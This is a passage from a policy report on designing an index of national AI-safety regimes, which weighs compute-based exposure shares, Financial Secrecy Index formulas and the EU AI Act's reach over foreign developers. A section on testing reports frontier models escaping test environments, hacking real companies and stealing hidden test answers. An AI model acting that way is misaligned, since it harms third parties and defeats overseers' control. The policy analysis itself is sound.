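The best rule is to count the release against the developer's home state, because the release is the last moment when one government can control the model. That state is China for Kimi and the United States for Ergo. The index should then judge each state on its rules about releases. The American rules appear to have a gap. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's new voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so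 far.

Counting Kimi toward China's share of the risk forever would be unfair, because if Moonshot had kept the weights private, somebody else would probably have released an equally good model before long. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese and American open-weight models are about three months apart. If that gap is typical, the Chinese release brought free access forward by roughly three months, and the index could stop counting it toward China's share after about that long.

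The weight a country should get for releasing an open-weight model is harder to express in H100-equivalents. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training the existing Kimi K3 further, so the extra compute may be a poor measure of what the release made available. Moonshot's own computing power also doesn't reflect how many people run the model elsewhere. For each country, an index could instead list the number of open-weight models its developers have released that are within, say, six months of the frontier, next to the number of restricted models the country is known to host.

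Such a count would not measure harm alone, because defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

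Police and laboratory regulators still have work to do in states where people use the model, even if those states have hardly any chips.

### Why the frontier still deserves most of the attention

Defenders of proportional shares can reply that new dangers still appear first in a few places. The most capable models AISI has tested have always been closed. In April 2026, two of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen. AISI did not assume that open-weight models would match those jumps with the same delay as before. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

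The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. By the time an open-weight model matches an earlier closed one, testers have had months to study what such a model can do and defenders have had months to prepare, a warning the first developer did not have. The true lag is probably longer than the published figures because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

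The use of AI models has spread much further than the ability to make them. All the open-weight models that Raschka names come from American or Chinese companies. Staying at the frontier is extremely expensive. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Skilled people are also scarce. Epoch AI recounts that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages. Most states lack the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and many that have enough would struggle to find people to design it.

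This is a strong argument against counting every state equally, but a less convincing one for weighting states strictly by their share of compute. A foreign developer can rent a small state's chips and bring its own staff. A lag of three to seven months is also shorter than the year or two a legislature may need to change a law, so a state that waits until a dangerous ability becomes freely available will probably act too late.

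### Three shapes of exposure

An index-maker can build these arguments into the exposure share in at least three ways. *Proportional* exposure gives each state its share of frontier activity. *Threshold* exposure counts a state fully once it has enough chips for a large training run and ignores it below that level. *Proportional with a floor* gives every state a small minimum and divides the rest in proportion:

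exposure share = floor + (1 − number of states × floor) × share of activity

The table applies all three to an invented world of five states that together have 20 million H100-equivalents. The threshold is 200,000, or 1% of the total, and states above it count equally. The floor is 4%. Each cell in the last three columns gives the exposure share, followed by the contribution.

| State | Share of activity | Control gap | Proportional | Threshold | With a floor |
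|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 40 | 72% → 28.8 | 25% → 10.0 | 61.6% → 24.6 |
| B | 20% | 50 | 20% → 10.0 | 25% → 12.5 | 20% → 10.0 |
| C | 6% | 60 | 6% → 3.6 | 25% → 15.0 | 8.8% → 5.3 |
| D | 1.5% | 90 | 1.5% → 1.4 | 25% → 22.5 | 5.2% → 4.7 |
| E | 0.5% | 90 | 0.5% → 0.5 | 0% → 0 | 4.4% → 4.0 |
| World | 100% | | 44.2 | 60.0 | 48.6 |

State D has poor laws and 300,000 H100-equivalents. It accounts for 3% of the world's uncontrolled risk under proportional exposure, 10% with a floor and 38% under the threshold. State E has the same laws and a third as many chips. The threshold removes it from the total, although it could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A government just below the threshold could also keep its exposure at zero by building its next data centre abroad.

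If serious incidents were about as frequent per chip in small states as in large ones, that would support the view that a country's share of the risk is proportional to its share of compute. Checking this would require a register of incidents that records where each model was trained and where it ran.

The threshold needs evidence that dangerous abilities are absent below some level of training compute and present above it. The jumps that AISI saw in April look like steps, but outsiders can't tell whether extra training compute caused them, because developers rarely publish the figures. More efficient methods would also keep lowering the level of compute at which these abilities appear. If the line stayed fixed, more states would cross it over time. A state with 19,000 H100-equivalents would pass 200,000 in about two years if its stock grew at Emberson's rate of 3.3-fold a year. *New global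 AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that quarterly chip sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the state would take just over two and a half years. States differ a lot, so many would take longer, but the threshold index would gradually turn into equal counting.

A floor would be justified if attackers did serious harm from places with hardly any chips, by running stolen or open-weight models. The Firefox experiment shows that such attacks are cheap to prepare, but it took place in a laboratory. Tracing real attacks to servers scattered around the world, with little relation to national computing power, would support a larger floor, while a small one would be enough if most attacks came from big cloud companies' data centres. An equal floor suits dangers that need only one permissive place, such as a stolen model running on a server. Like equal counting,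 it accounts poorly for users.

Setting a floor of 0.1% for each of 193 states means assuming that about 19% of the exposure is unrelated to how many chips a state has. The American exposure share would drop from 72% to 58% and the Chinese share from 10% to 8%, while the combined share of the other 191 states would rise from 18% to 34%. Nobody has evidence that 19% is more accurate than 5% or 40%, so an index that uses a floor should publish its results for several values.

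A small floor is still easier to defend than no floor, because a state with few chips clearly has some chance of hosting something dangerous. The threshold would work better as a warning next to a state's name than as its exposure share. For example, the index could flag every state that has a poor regime score and roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month.

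## How should a state's share be combined with its regime score?

Whatever form the exposure share takes, an index-maker still needs a formula for combining it with the control gap. The examples so far have multiplied the two. The Tax Justice Network faced a similar choice for its Financial Secrecy Index and has used a less obvious formula for more than a decade. Outside statisticians have checked how that formula affects the ranking, so anyone building an AI index can learn from their results.

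### How the Financial Secrecy Index combines law and scale

The Financial Secrecy Index ranks 141 countries and territories by how much they contribute to financial secrecy. Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) describes its two components. The first is a secrecy score, which corresponds to the control gap. Researchers answer more than 100 questions about a jurisdiction's laws, sort the answers into 20 indicators, and average the indicators into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. The second is the "global scale weight", the jurisdiction's share of the world's exports of financial services, which corresponds to the exposure share. For the 2022 edition, 111 of the 141 jurisdictions had reported their exports, and the researchers estimated exports for the other 30 from investment data.

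The group explains the difference between the two parts by comparing them to gun laws and gun sales. Lenient laws that let people buy powerful weapons create a *potential* risk of mass shootings, and the *actual* risk depends on how many guns people buy. Similarly, a state with no rules for frontier developers has a high potential risk, and its exposure share gives some idea of the actual risk. The share is a rougher guide than gun sales, because most AI chips never run a frontier model.

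The formula for combining the two parts is

index value = (secrecy score)³ × ∛(global scale weight)

The group then divides each jurisdiction's value by the sum of all the values and presents the result as that jurisdiction's percentage of the world's financial secrecy.

Cobham and colleagues, who helped to create the index, explained in 2015 that they wanted neither secrecy nor scale to dominate the ranking. Scale weights vary far more than secrecy scores, so the researchers looked for a simple way to make the two vary by similar amounts. Cubing the secrecy score widens the differences between jurisdictions, and taking the cube root of the scale weight narrows them.

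As a result, a small market with very bad laws can rank above a much larger one with better laws. Tax Justice Network's *Introducing the Real Estate Secrecy Index* (2026) applies the same formula to commercial property. The United Arab Emirates, with a market of $235 billion and a secrecy score of 100, ranks seventh, one place above the United Kingdom, with a market of $1,534 billion and a score of 80. If market size were simply multiplied by secrecy score, the UK's figure would be about five times the UAE's.

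### Four invented states

The table applies both formulas to four invented states. It leaves out the remaining 16% of the world's frontier activity.

| State | Control gap | Exposure share | Plain multiplication | Part of total | Cube formula | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 72% | 36.0 | 84% | 112,000 | 37% |
| B | 60 | 10% | 6.0 | 14% | 100,300 | 33% |
| C | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 2% | 17,400 | 6% |
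| D | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.2% | 72,900 | 24% |

A's exposure share is 720 times D's, and D's control gap is 1.8 times A's. Multiplying share by gap therefore makes A's contribution 400 times D's. The cube formula takes the cube root of the share, which reduces the first ratio to about 9, and cubes the gap, which raises the second to 5.8. A's contribution is then about 1.5 times D's.

Plain multiplication shows where the risk is, as long as risk rises in proportion to both the gap and the share. The cube formula can't show this, because it assigns 24% of the total to a state with 0.1% of the world's activity. It comes closer to ranking states by how bad their laws are, but D has by far the worst laws and still ranks third. The control gap on its own gives a better ranking of laws. The cube formula is perhaps most useful for listing governments to watch, some because they are large and others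 because their laws are very bad.

### Should an AI index avoid plain multiplication?

Tax Justice Network sees three main problems with plain multiplication. One is that secrecy scores run from 0 to 100 while scale weights run from 0 to 1. This doesn't seem to matter, because writing the weights as percentages would multiply every result by 100 and leave the ranking unchanged. Another is that the weights must add up to 1 while the scores have no fixed total. This is an advantage for an AI index, because when the shares add up to 1, the contributions add up to a weighted average of the control gaps.

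The third and more serious problem is that a few jurisdictions have very large weights and most have tiny ones. Simply multiplying weight by regime score therefore makes scale decide almost the whole ranking, and most governments could rewrite their laws without moving much in it. An AI index would have this problem too, which is a reason not to rank governments by their contributions. But if frontier activity is that concentrated, an accurate estimate of where the risk lies must be just as uneven.

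The group also defends its formula by arguing that very secretive jurisdictions push others to relax their rules in a "race to the bottom", and so do more harm than their own volume of business suggests. *Shallow and Uneven Progress towards Global Financial Transparency* (Janský, Palanský and Wójcik, 2023) gives banking secrecy as an example. In Switzerland, only two bank officials needed to know who held an account. To compete, Luxembourg required only one official to know, and Austria required none.

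A state with very lax AI rules might put similar pressure on its neighbours if they feared that their developers would move there. That would be a fair reason to count bad laws more heavily. Safety rules may also compensate for one another's failures, in which case a state with none of them could be more than twice as dangerous as a state with half. An index-maker who believes this can cube the control gap and leave the exposure share unchanged. A's contribution would then be 123 times D's. But nobody has shown that three is the right power, so an index that uses it should also publish the results for powers of one and two.

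The cube root is harder to justify because it makes the result depend on where borders run. Suppose A splits into two countries with the same laws, each with half of A's activity. Under plain multiplication, each half contributes 18, so the total is still 36. Under the cube formula, each half gets about 88,900, so together they get 59% more than A did, even though the laws and total activity are unchanged. For the same reason, the percentages the Tax Justice Network publishes are hard to interpret as shares of a real quantity.

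### What the auditors found

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), which advises on how to build indices, audited the 2018 edition. *The JRC Statistical Audit of the Financial Secrecy Index 2018* (Becker and Saisana, 2018) covers 112 jurisdictions that together had 99.3% of the world's exports of financial services. It examines how far the final ranking depended on secrecy and how far on scale.

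Their main tool was the Kendall rank correlation, which measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of all possible pairs of jurisdictions (6,216 pairs in this case) that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Under the official formula, the correlation between the final ranking and the scale ranking was 0.69. Of two jurisdictions picked at random, the one with more financial business had about an 85% chance of ranking higher. The correlation with the secrecy ranking was −0.05, so knowing which had the more secretive laws would hardly help you guess which ranked higher.

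Becker and Saisana also calculated a correlation ratio, which ranges from 0 to 1 and shows roughly how much of the variation in the index values one component can account for, even if the relationship is curved. For the official formula it was 0.64 for scale and 0.02 for secrecy, so the two statistics agree.

They then tried three other formulas. The table gives the rank correlations and shows where four jurisdictions would have placed.

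| Formula | Correlation with scale | Correlation with secrecy | United States | Germany | Luxembourg | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplication | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1st | 7th | 2nd | 28th |
| Official cube formula | 0.69 | −0.05 | 2nd | 7th | 6th | 9th |
| Secrecy × logarithm of scale | 0.25 | 0.39 | 22nd | 35th | 34th | 2nd |
| Average of secrecy and logarithm of scale | 0.28 | 0.37 | 14th | 22nd | 17th | 2nd |

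A logarithm counts every tenfold increase equally, so going from 0.1% of the world's business to 1% matters as much as going from 1% to 10%. This balances the two components well, but Becker and Saisana warn that it strongly distorts the real sizes of financial sectors. The United States drops to 22nd when the formula multiplies secrecy by the logarithm of scale. Logarithms would be especially awkward for AI because many states have practically no frontier activity, and zero has no logarithm.

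The secrecy correlation is negative under plain multiplication because large financial centres tend to have better laws. Becker and Saisana measured this tendency with the Spearman rank correlation, which compares each jurisdiction's position in two rankings and also runs from −1 to 1. It was −0.52 between scale and secrecy. They call this reassuring, since it would be worse if the biggest centres were also the most secretive. But the negative relationship makes it hard for a formula's scores to follow one component closely without correlating negatively with the other. An AI index might well have the same difficulty, because the *Global Index for AI Safety* gave its highest score to the United States and its third highest to China.

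Tax Justice Network says that changes in rank result primarily from changes in law. This claim and the audit's finding can both be right, because the group is describing changes over time, while the auditors compared jurisdictions at one moment. If a country cuts its secrecy score by 1%, its index value falls by about 3%, whereas a 1% cut in its scale weight lowers the value by only a third of 1%. A government that changes its laws to reduce secrecy therefore lowers its index value nine times as much as it would with the same percentage cut in scale. But secrecy scores rarely differ by much more than a factor of two between jurisdictions, while scale weights can differ by a factor of hundreds, so scale still accounts for most of the difference in their index values.

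The official formula does draw attention to some jurisdictions that would rank low by scale alone. Kenya was 57th by scale but 27th in the index, and the Bahamas were 60th by scale but 19th.

Becker and Saisana recommended not combining the two components. They suggested a chart with scale on one axis and secrecy on the other, where readers could look for jurisdictions that are very large or very secretive. They accepted that some people would find a single number "irresistible", and that a ranking is useful for campaigning. If a ranking was published, they suggested extra reports on the jurisdictions that reach the top 30 under any of the formulas, which would have added 16 jurisdictions to the official 30.

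A chart would suit an AI index well. In the four-state example, A would be alone at the far right and D would be at the top left. The index-maker could also draw curves through points with the same contribution, so that readers could see both where the risk is and whose laws are worst without choosing a formula. The exposure-share axis would need a logarithmic scale, or nearly every state would be crowded against the left edge. This distorts less than putting the logarithm in the formula, because the axis labels still give the true shares.

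### What each formula encourages governments to do

A government can lower its contribution by improving its rules or by losing its developers. The two formulas treat these changes very differently, as the table shows for state A.

| Change in state A | Plain multiplication | Cube formula |
|---|---|---|
| Control gap falls from 50 to 40 | −20% | −49% |
| Exposure share halves, from 72% to 36% | −50% | −21% |

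The cube formula gives the better incentive here, because under it a ten-point reform lowers A's figure more than losing half of its frontier activity would. It also gives small states more reason to act. If D's control gap falls from 90 to 80, the total for all four states drops by 7% under the cube formula but by only 0.02% under plain multiplication.

Plain multiplication works better than the cube formula when developers move to a laxer state, as in the earlier example of a government that drives them abroad. If 10% of the world's frontier activity moves from A to D, plain multiplication puts A's contribution at 31 and D's at 9.1. The cube formula gives D more than three times A's figure, even though A still has six times as much activity.

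Switzerland's figure in the Financial Secrecy Index improved partly because the country lost business. According to Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index 2020 reports progress on global transparency* (2020), Switzerland reduced its supply of secrecy by 12% and lost first place in the ranking for the first time since 2011. Its secrecy score had improved from 76 to 74, which accounts for a fall of about 8% under the index's formula. The rest came from Swiss firms doing less business with foreigners. If that business went somewhere more secretive, the Swiss improvement overstates how much the world gained.

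A government might take credit for a fall it did not cause, or avoid strict rules for fear that developers would leave. Janský and colleagues describe this fear in finance as a prisoners' dilemma, in which every country would gain if all became more transparent, but each worries that acting alone will drive away business.

The worry has some basis. Janský and colleagues cite one study in which deposits in tax havens fell by 11.5%, compared with deposits elsewhere, after governments began exchanging information on bank accounts automatically. Other research they cite found that the effect weakened over time, partly because tax evaders moved money to havens that had not joined the exchange. They conclude that countries have to cooperate to reduce secrecy.

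### Separating changes in law from changes in share

An index-maker can show why a contribution changed by splitting the change into two parts:

change in contribution = (change in gap × old share) + (change in share × new gap)

Suppose that A's control gap falls from 50 to 45 while its exposure share falls from 72% to 60%. Its contribution drops from 36 to 27. Better rules account for 3.6 points of the drop, and the loss of activity accounts for the other 5.4. Crediting the government with all 9 points would be misleading.

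A simpler method is to keep the exposure shares fixed between editions, much as statisticians price the same basket of goods each month to measure inflation. Any change in a state's contribution then comes from its regime score. The Tax Justice Network has done something similar since 2025, updating its legal indicators in batches every few months but its scale weights only once a year, so most updates during the year reflect changes in law.

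Fixed shares hide the movement of developers to laxer states, so an AI index also has to publish a total with updated shares. If the fixed-share total falls while the updated-share total rises, laws have improved but activity has moved to states with weaker laws. The shares need updating at least once a year because chip sales are growing fast.

Changes in the scoring method can also be mistaken for changes in the countries themselves. The Cayman Islands rose from third place to first in the 2020 edition. The press release attributes the rise mainly to a 21% increase in the financial services it sold to foreigners, but under the formula, that increase would raise its index value by only about 7%. The increase in its secrecy score from 72 to 76 would raise it by about 18%, and that score went up because the group had tightened its criteria and Cayman had not kept up. Rescoring the previous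 edition under the new criteria would show how much of a change is real.

Janský and colleagues handle changing criteria differently, dividing each jurisdiction's secrecy score by the average for that year so that they can compare 71 jurisdictions across five editions. This method can compare countries with one another, but it can't show whether the world as a whole has improved, because the average is always 1.

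### Testing how much the data matter

The Cayman Islands fell from first place to 14th in the next edition, largely because of better data. According to *US lands top spot as world’s biggest enabler of financial secrecy*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the territory had disclosed for the first time the value of the services it sold to foreigners, which was far lower than researchers had believed. The Tax Justice Network had previously estimated these sales from the investments held in Cayman, which are unusually large for the amount of services it sells. Cayman's secrecy score had also improved.

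Cayman Finance, the local industry body, had complained about this two years earlier, though it had an obvious interest in a better ranking. Mondaq's *Flawed Cayman Finance challenges credibility of Tax Justice Network's biannual Financial Secrecy* presents its claim that the estimate was nearly nine times too high, and that correcting this alone would have moved Cayman from first place to sixth. If the claim is right, the error only roughly doubled Cayman's index value because the formula takes the cube root of the weight, whereas plain multiplication would have made the value nearly nine times too high.

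The same softening would help with China, whose share ranges from about 5% when measured by ownership of AI computing power to 34% when measured by notable models. With a control gap of 50, its contribution under plain multiplication ranges from 2.5 to 17, depending on the measure. Under the cube formula, the highest contribution is less than twice the lowest.

However, cubing greatly magnifies errors in the regime score. If the *Global Index for AI Safety* gave Argentina 16.7 points by mistake for its police unit, the country's control gap should be 88.8 instead of 72.1. Correcting the error raises Argentina's contribution by 23% under plain multiplication and by 87% under the cube formula. National scores for AI safety are still crude, so an index that cubes them relies most on some of its least reliable data.

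Sensitivity tests show how much such choices matter. Becker and Saisana recalculated the Financial Secrecy Index 32 times, using eight measures of scale and different ways of rescaling and averaging the legal indicators. They reported a range of ranks for each jurisdiction, leaving out the highest and lowest tenth of results. The official formula stayed the same.

| Jurisdiction | Official rank in 2018 | Range in the tests |
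|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1 | 1 to 6 |
| United States | 2 | 3 to 22 |
| Cayman Islands | 3 | 1 to 37 |
| United Kingdom | 23 | 55 to 106 |
| Bermuda | 36 | 4 to 104 |

The United Kingdom's official rank was well outside its range, and Bermuda could have ranked almost anywhere. Becker and Saisana still considered the overall ranking reasonably robust, and noted that some alternative measures, such as trade in goods, might be poor guides to financial secrecy. The choice of scale measure had more effect than either of the other choices they tested, even though all eight measures were strongly correlated.

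An AI index should run at least three such tests. It should measure each state's share by who owns the chips and by training compute, instead of by where the chips are located. It should also vary the weights within the regime score and try more than one formula. If a state is in the top five every time, readers can be fairly confident that it belongs there. If its rank moves from 4th to 104th, the index should print the range instead of the rank.

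### Scoring a country together with its territories

The index-maker also has to decide what counts as one state. The United Kingdom's overseas territories and crown dependencies, such as the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Jersey, have their own financial laws, but London must approve them and the British Crown appoints key officials. The Tax Justice Network ranks each territory separately but argues that the United Kingdom bears political responsibility for them all.

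To score the group, researchers can simply add up the members' scale weights. The secrecy scores are harder to combine, and Tax Justice Network considers four ways:

- Find the worst score of any member on each of the 20 indicators, then average those 20 scores.
- Use the overall score of the most secretive member.
- Average the members' overall scores, counting each member equally.
- Average the overall scores, counting each member in proportion to its scale weight.

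BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) gives scores of 45 for the United Kingdom, 72 for the British Virgin Islands and 73 for the Cayman Islands. Suppose these three were the whole group, and the United Kingdom had 90% of its business and the two territories 5% each (invented percentages). The most secretive member's score is 73, the equal average is 63 and the weighted average is 48. The indicator-by-indicator method gives at least 73, and more if Cayman does better than another member on any indicator.

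Choosing 73 over 48 makes the group's contribution about 1.5 times as large under plain multiplication and the index value about 3.6 times as large under the cube formula.

The Tax Justice Network considers the indicator-by-indicator method most consistent with its weakest-link approach, because people who want to hide money can pick whichever territory has the loosest rule for their purpose. It notes that the weighted average emphasises the United Kingdom's relative transparency over its network of territories. In 2020, dependencies of OECD countries had an average secrecy score of 73, against 54 for the OECD countries, so a method that mostly reflects the parent country can considerably understate the secrecy of its dependencies.

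An AI index would have to make the same choice for China and Hong Kong, or for a federal country whose states pass their own AI laws. The weighted average is the best default. If share is simply multiplied by score, the group contributes exactly as much as its members would separately, so nobody can change the total by redrawing the group. The indicator-by-indicator method is better if developers can easily divide their work, because the group's worst rules then apply in practice. For example, a developer could train a model in the territory with no testing rules and store its weights in the one with no security rules.

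The index can also show political responsibility without mixing the scores by listing each territory on its own line under the country that has the power to change its laws. It can still count the territory's activity only once in the world total.

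## How should laws that bind foreign developers be scored?

The European Union hosts very little frontier AI. Mistral is the only one of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index with its headquarters there. But the EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose AI model to Europeans, including OpenAI in San Francisco and Moonshot in Beijing.

An index that multiplies control gaps by exposure shares gives the EU almost no credit for binding foreign developers. Suppose the EU has 2% of the world's frontier activity (an invented figure) and tightens the AI Act enough to raise its own regime score by ten points. The world total falls by 0.2 points. If the same change also narrowed the control gap for American developers by one point, and they had 72% of the activity, the total would fall by another 0.72 points. Most of the benefit would come from activity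 outside the EU, and the formula would either credit that part to another country or miss it.

Legal reach, the share of the world's frontier activity that a jurisdiction's law binds, is meant to account for laws that bind foreign developers. Measuring it takes some care, because a law can formally bind a company but have little influence on what it does.

### What the AI Act demands of a foreign developer

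The EU AI Act's scope depends on where a company offers its model, regardless of where its chips are. Under Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether the provider is in the EU or elsewhere. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is on the market once it is first available there, for example as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

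The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level in California's law. At the training speed assumed earlier, a company with 10,000 H100s could pass that level in 29 days. The developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass this level. The developer can argue that the model is weaker than expected for its compute, and the Commission can accept or reject this.

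The Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that developers were starting to improve models by letting them reason for longer when they answer. This power is useful because the threshold may miss that kind of progress.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft, which means that a European law sets security duties for data centres in Tennessee. Fortune (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the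 systemic risks the rules cover. These rules address catastrophic risk much more directly than the cybersecurity laws that earned countries points in the *Global Index for AI Safety*.

A foreign developer must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* reproduces the list of the representative's duties, which include checking that the developer has drawn up its technical documents and met its obligations, and keeping a copy of the documents for officials. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact within the EU but has no control over the model.

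The Act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless their model has systemic risk. A Chinese company that posts a frontier model for Europeans to download therefore has the same duties as OpenAI. Companies that modify someone else's model usually don't take on these duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

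All these duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

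The maximum fine is 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, who points out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for withholding evidence without proving that its model is dangerous.

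### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Several frontier models broke into real computer systems in 2026 while their developers were testing them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped a secure test environment. The Next Web reports that they used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face and stole the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Days later, Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Reuters reported the announcement and said that both developers had briefed the Commission (Foo, 2026). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, partly by guessing passwords.

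These are small versions of the loss of control that the Act lists as a systemic risk. But Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed and used solely for scientific research. If the exemptions apply to such tests, the Act doesn't cover some of the times when a model is most dangerous, and the EU's legal reach is much smaller than it looks.

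The exemption for testing does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, designed to collect data about a system's intended use. If a model accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company, that probably does not fit the definition, even though it happens in real-world conditions.

The European Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The preamble partly supports this broad reading. *Recital 114* (European Commission) calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market and for measures to reduce risk throughout its life. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts models that a company uses purely internally, except that systemic-risk models should "always be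 subject to the relevant obligations". A preamble helps judges interpret a law but can't override its articles.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on sale. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that this assumption is a poor fit for AI agents that act on their own over long periods.

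The two readings are partly compatible. If a developer eventually sells a model in the EU, the Commission can plausibly ask how the developer tested and contained it beforehand, because the Act requires evaluations before release. If a model was already on sale when it escaped, the exemption for pre-market testing is hard to invoke. The difficult case is a model that never goes on sale, either because the developer drops it or keeps it for its own researchers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both exemptions unchanged.

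A court may soon have the chance to rule on the exemption. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said requests to leading developers asked whether they run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could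 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so the Commission may be ready to test the exemption.

Until then, an index should score the Act separately for released and unreleased models. The Act clearly applies to models on the European market, but whether it applies to models in testing is arguable, so a cautious scorer might give it half marks for those.

### How much hold does the EU have?

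Even where the Act covers a foreign developer, the EU can't send police into a laboratory in San Francisco. Its power over the developer comes mainly from the value of the European market. For example, a developer might have worldwide sales of €40 billion a year, including €8 billion in the EU, and face a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. It would probably rather meet a testing requirement that costs €50 million than risk the fine, and would rather pay one fine than give up the market. But if the EU told it to abandon its next model, it might well leave, because leaving would cost it at most €8 billion in yearly sales and obeying might cost it much more.

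Withdrawing a frontier AI model from a market reduces risk less than withdrawing most other products. If a company recalls a faulty toaster from Europe, Europeans are safer. If it withdraws an AI model from Europe, the model weights stay on servers in the United States, where thieves can steal them or the model can escape from another test. A pathogen designed with the model's help could still spread to Europe. The threat of losing sales may persuade a developer to be careful, but carrying out the threat removes little of the catastrophic risk and ends most of the EU's influence over the model. Withdrawing an open-weight model achieves even less, since existing copies remain in circulation.

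Anthropic's Mythos model shows how weak the EU's position can be when a developer doesn't offer a model in Europe. Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco in May 2026 to learn more about the model and ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic agreed to share it in June, after months of EU requests. The Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, so it might get a faster answer now, at least for models on the European market.

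Enforcement also requires staff. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that in mid-2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The Office now oversees companies that each employ thousands. In August the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Reading the replies alone must take a lot of staff time. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing.

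In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the incident report that the Act required. The duty to report was in force at the time, but the power to fine was not, so the case is better evidence about duties without penalties than about the Act as it now stands.

American politics could weaken enforcement too. After the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. A large fine for an American AI developer could therefore cost European exporters much more than it brings in.

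The EU's influence may, however, extend beyond what it can enforce. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, describes the "Brussels effect", in which international companies follow EU rules everywhere because one standard is simpler than several. This seems especially likely for safety testing, since a developer usually tests a model once and sells the same model worldwide. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, found that some organisations in the four African countries they studied face the Act's demands through contracts with European clients, even where the law doesn't directly apply to them. They warn against treating such commercial pressure as a legal obligation. An index should follow their advice and credit this pressure to the EU only where there is evidence that it changed what a developer did.

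Evidence so far shows that the EU can get information. The Commission has received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than most governments could expect. It is still unknown whether the Commission can make either company change how it trains or tests a model.

### How other laws reach foreign developers

Other jurisdictions besides the EU also regulate companies beyond their borders. The table, based mostly on the legal texts, compares the EU's Act with five other sets of rules.

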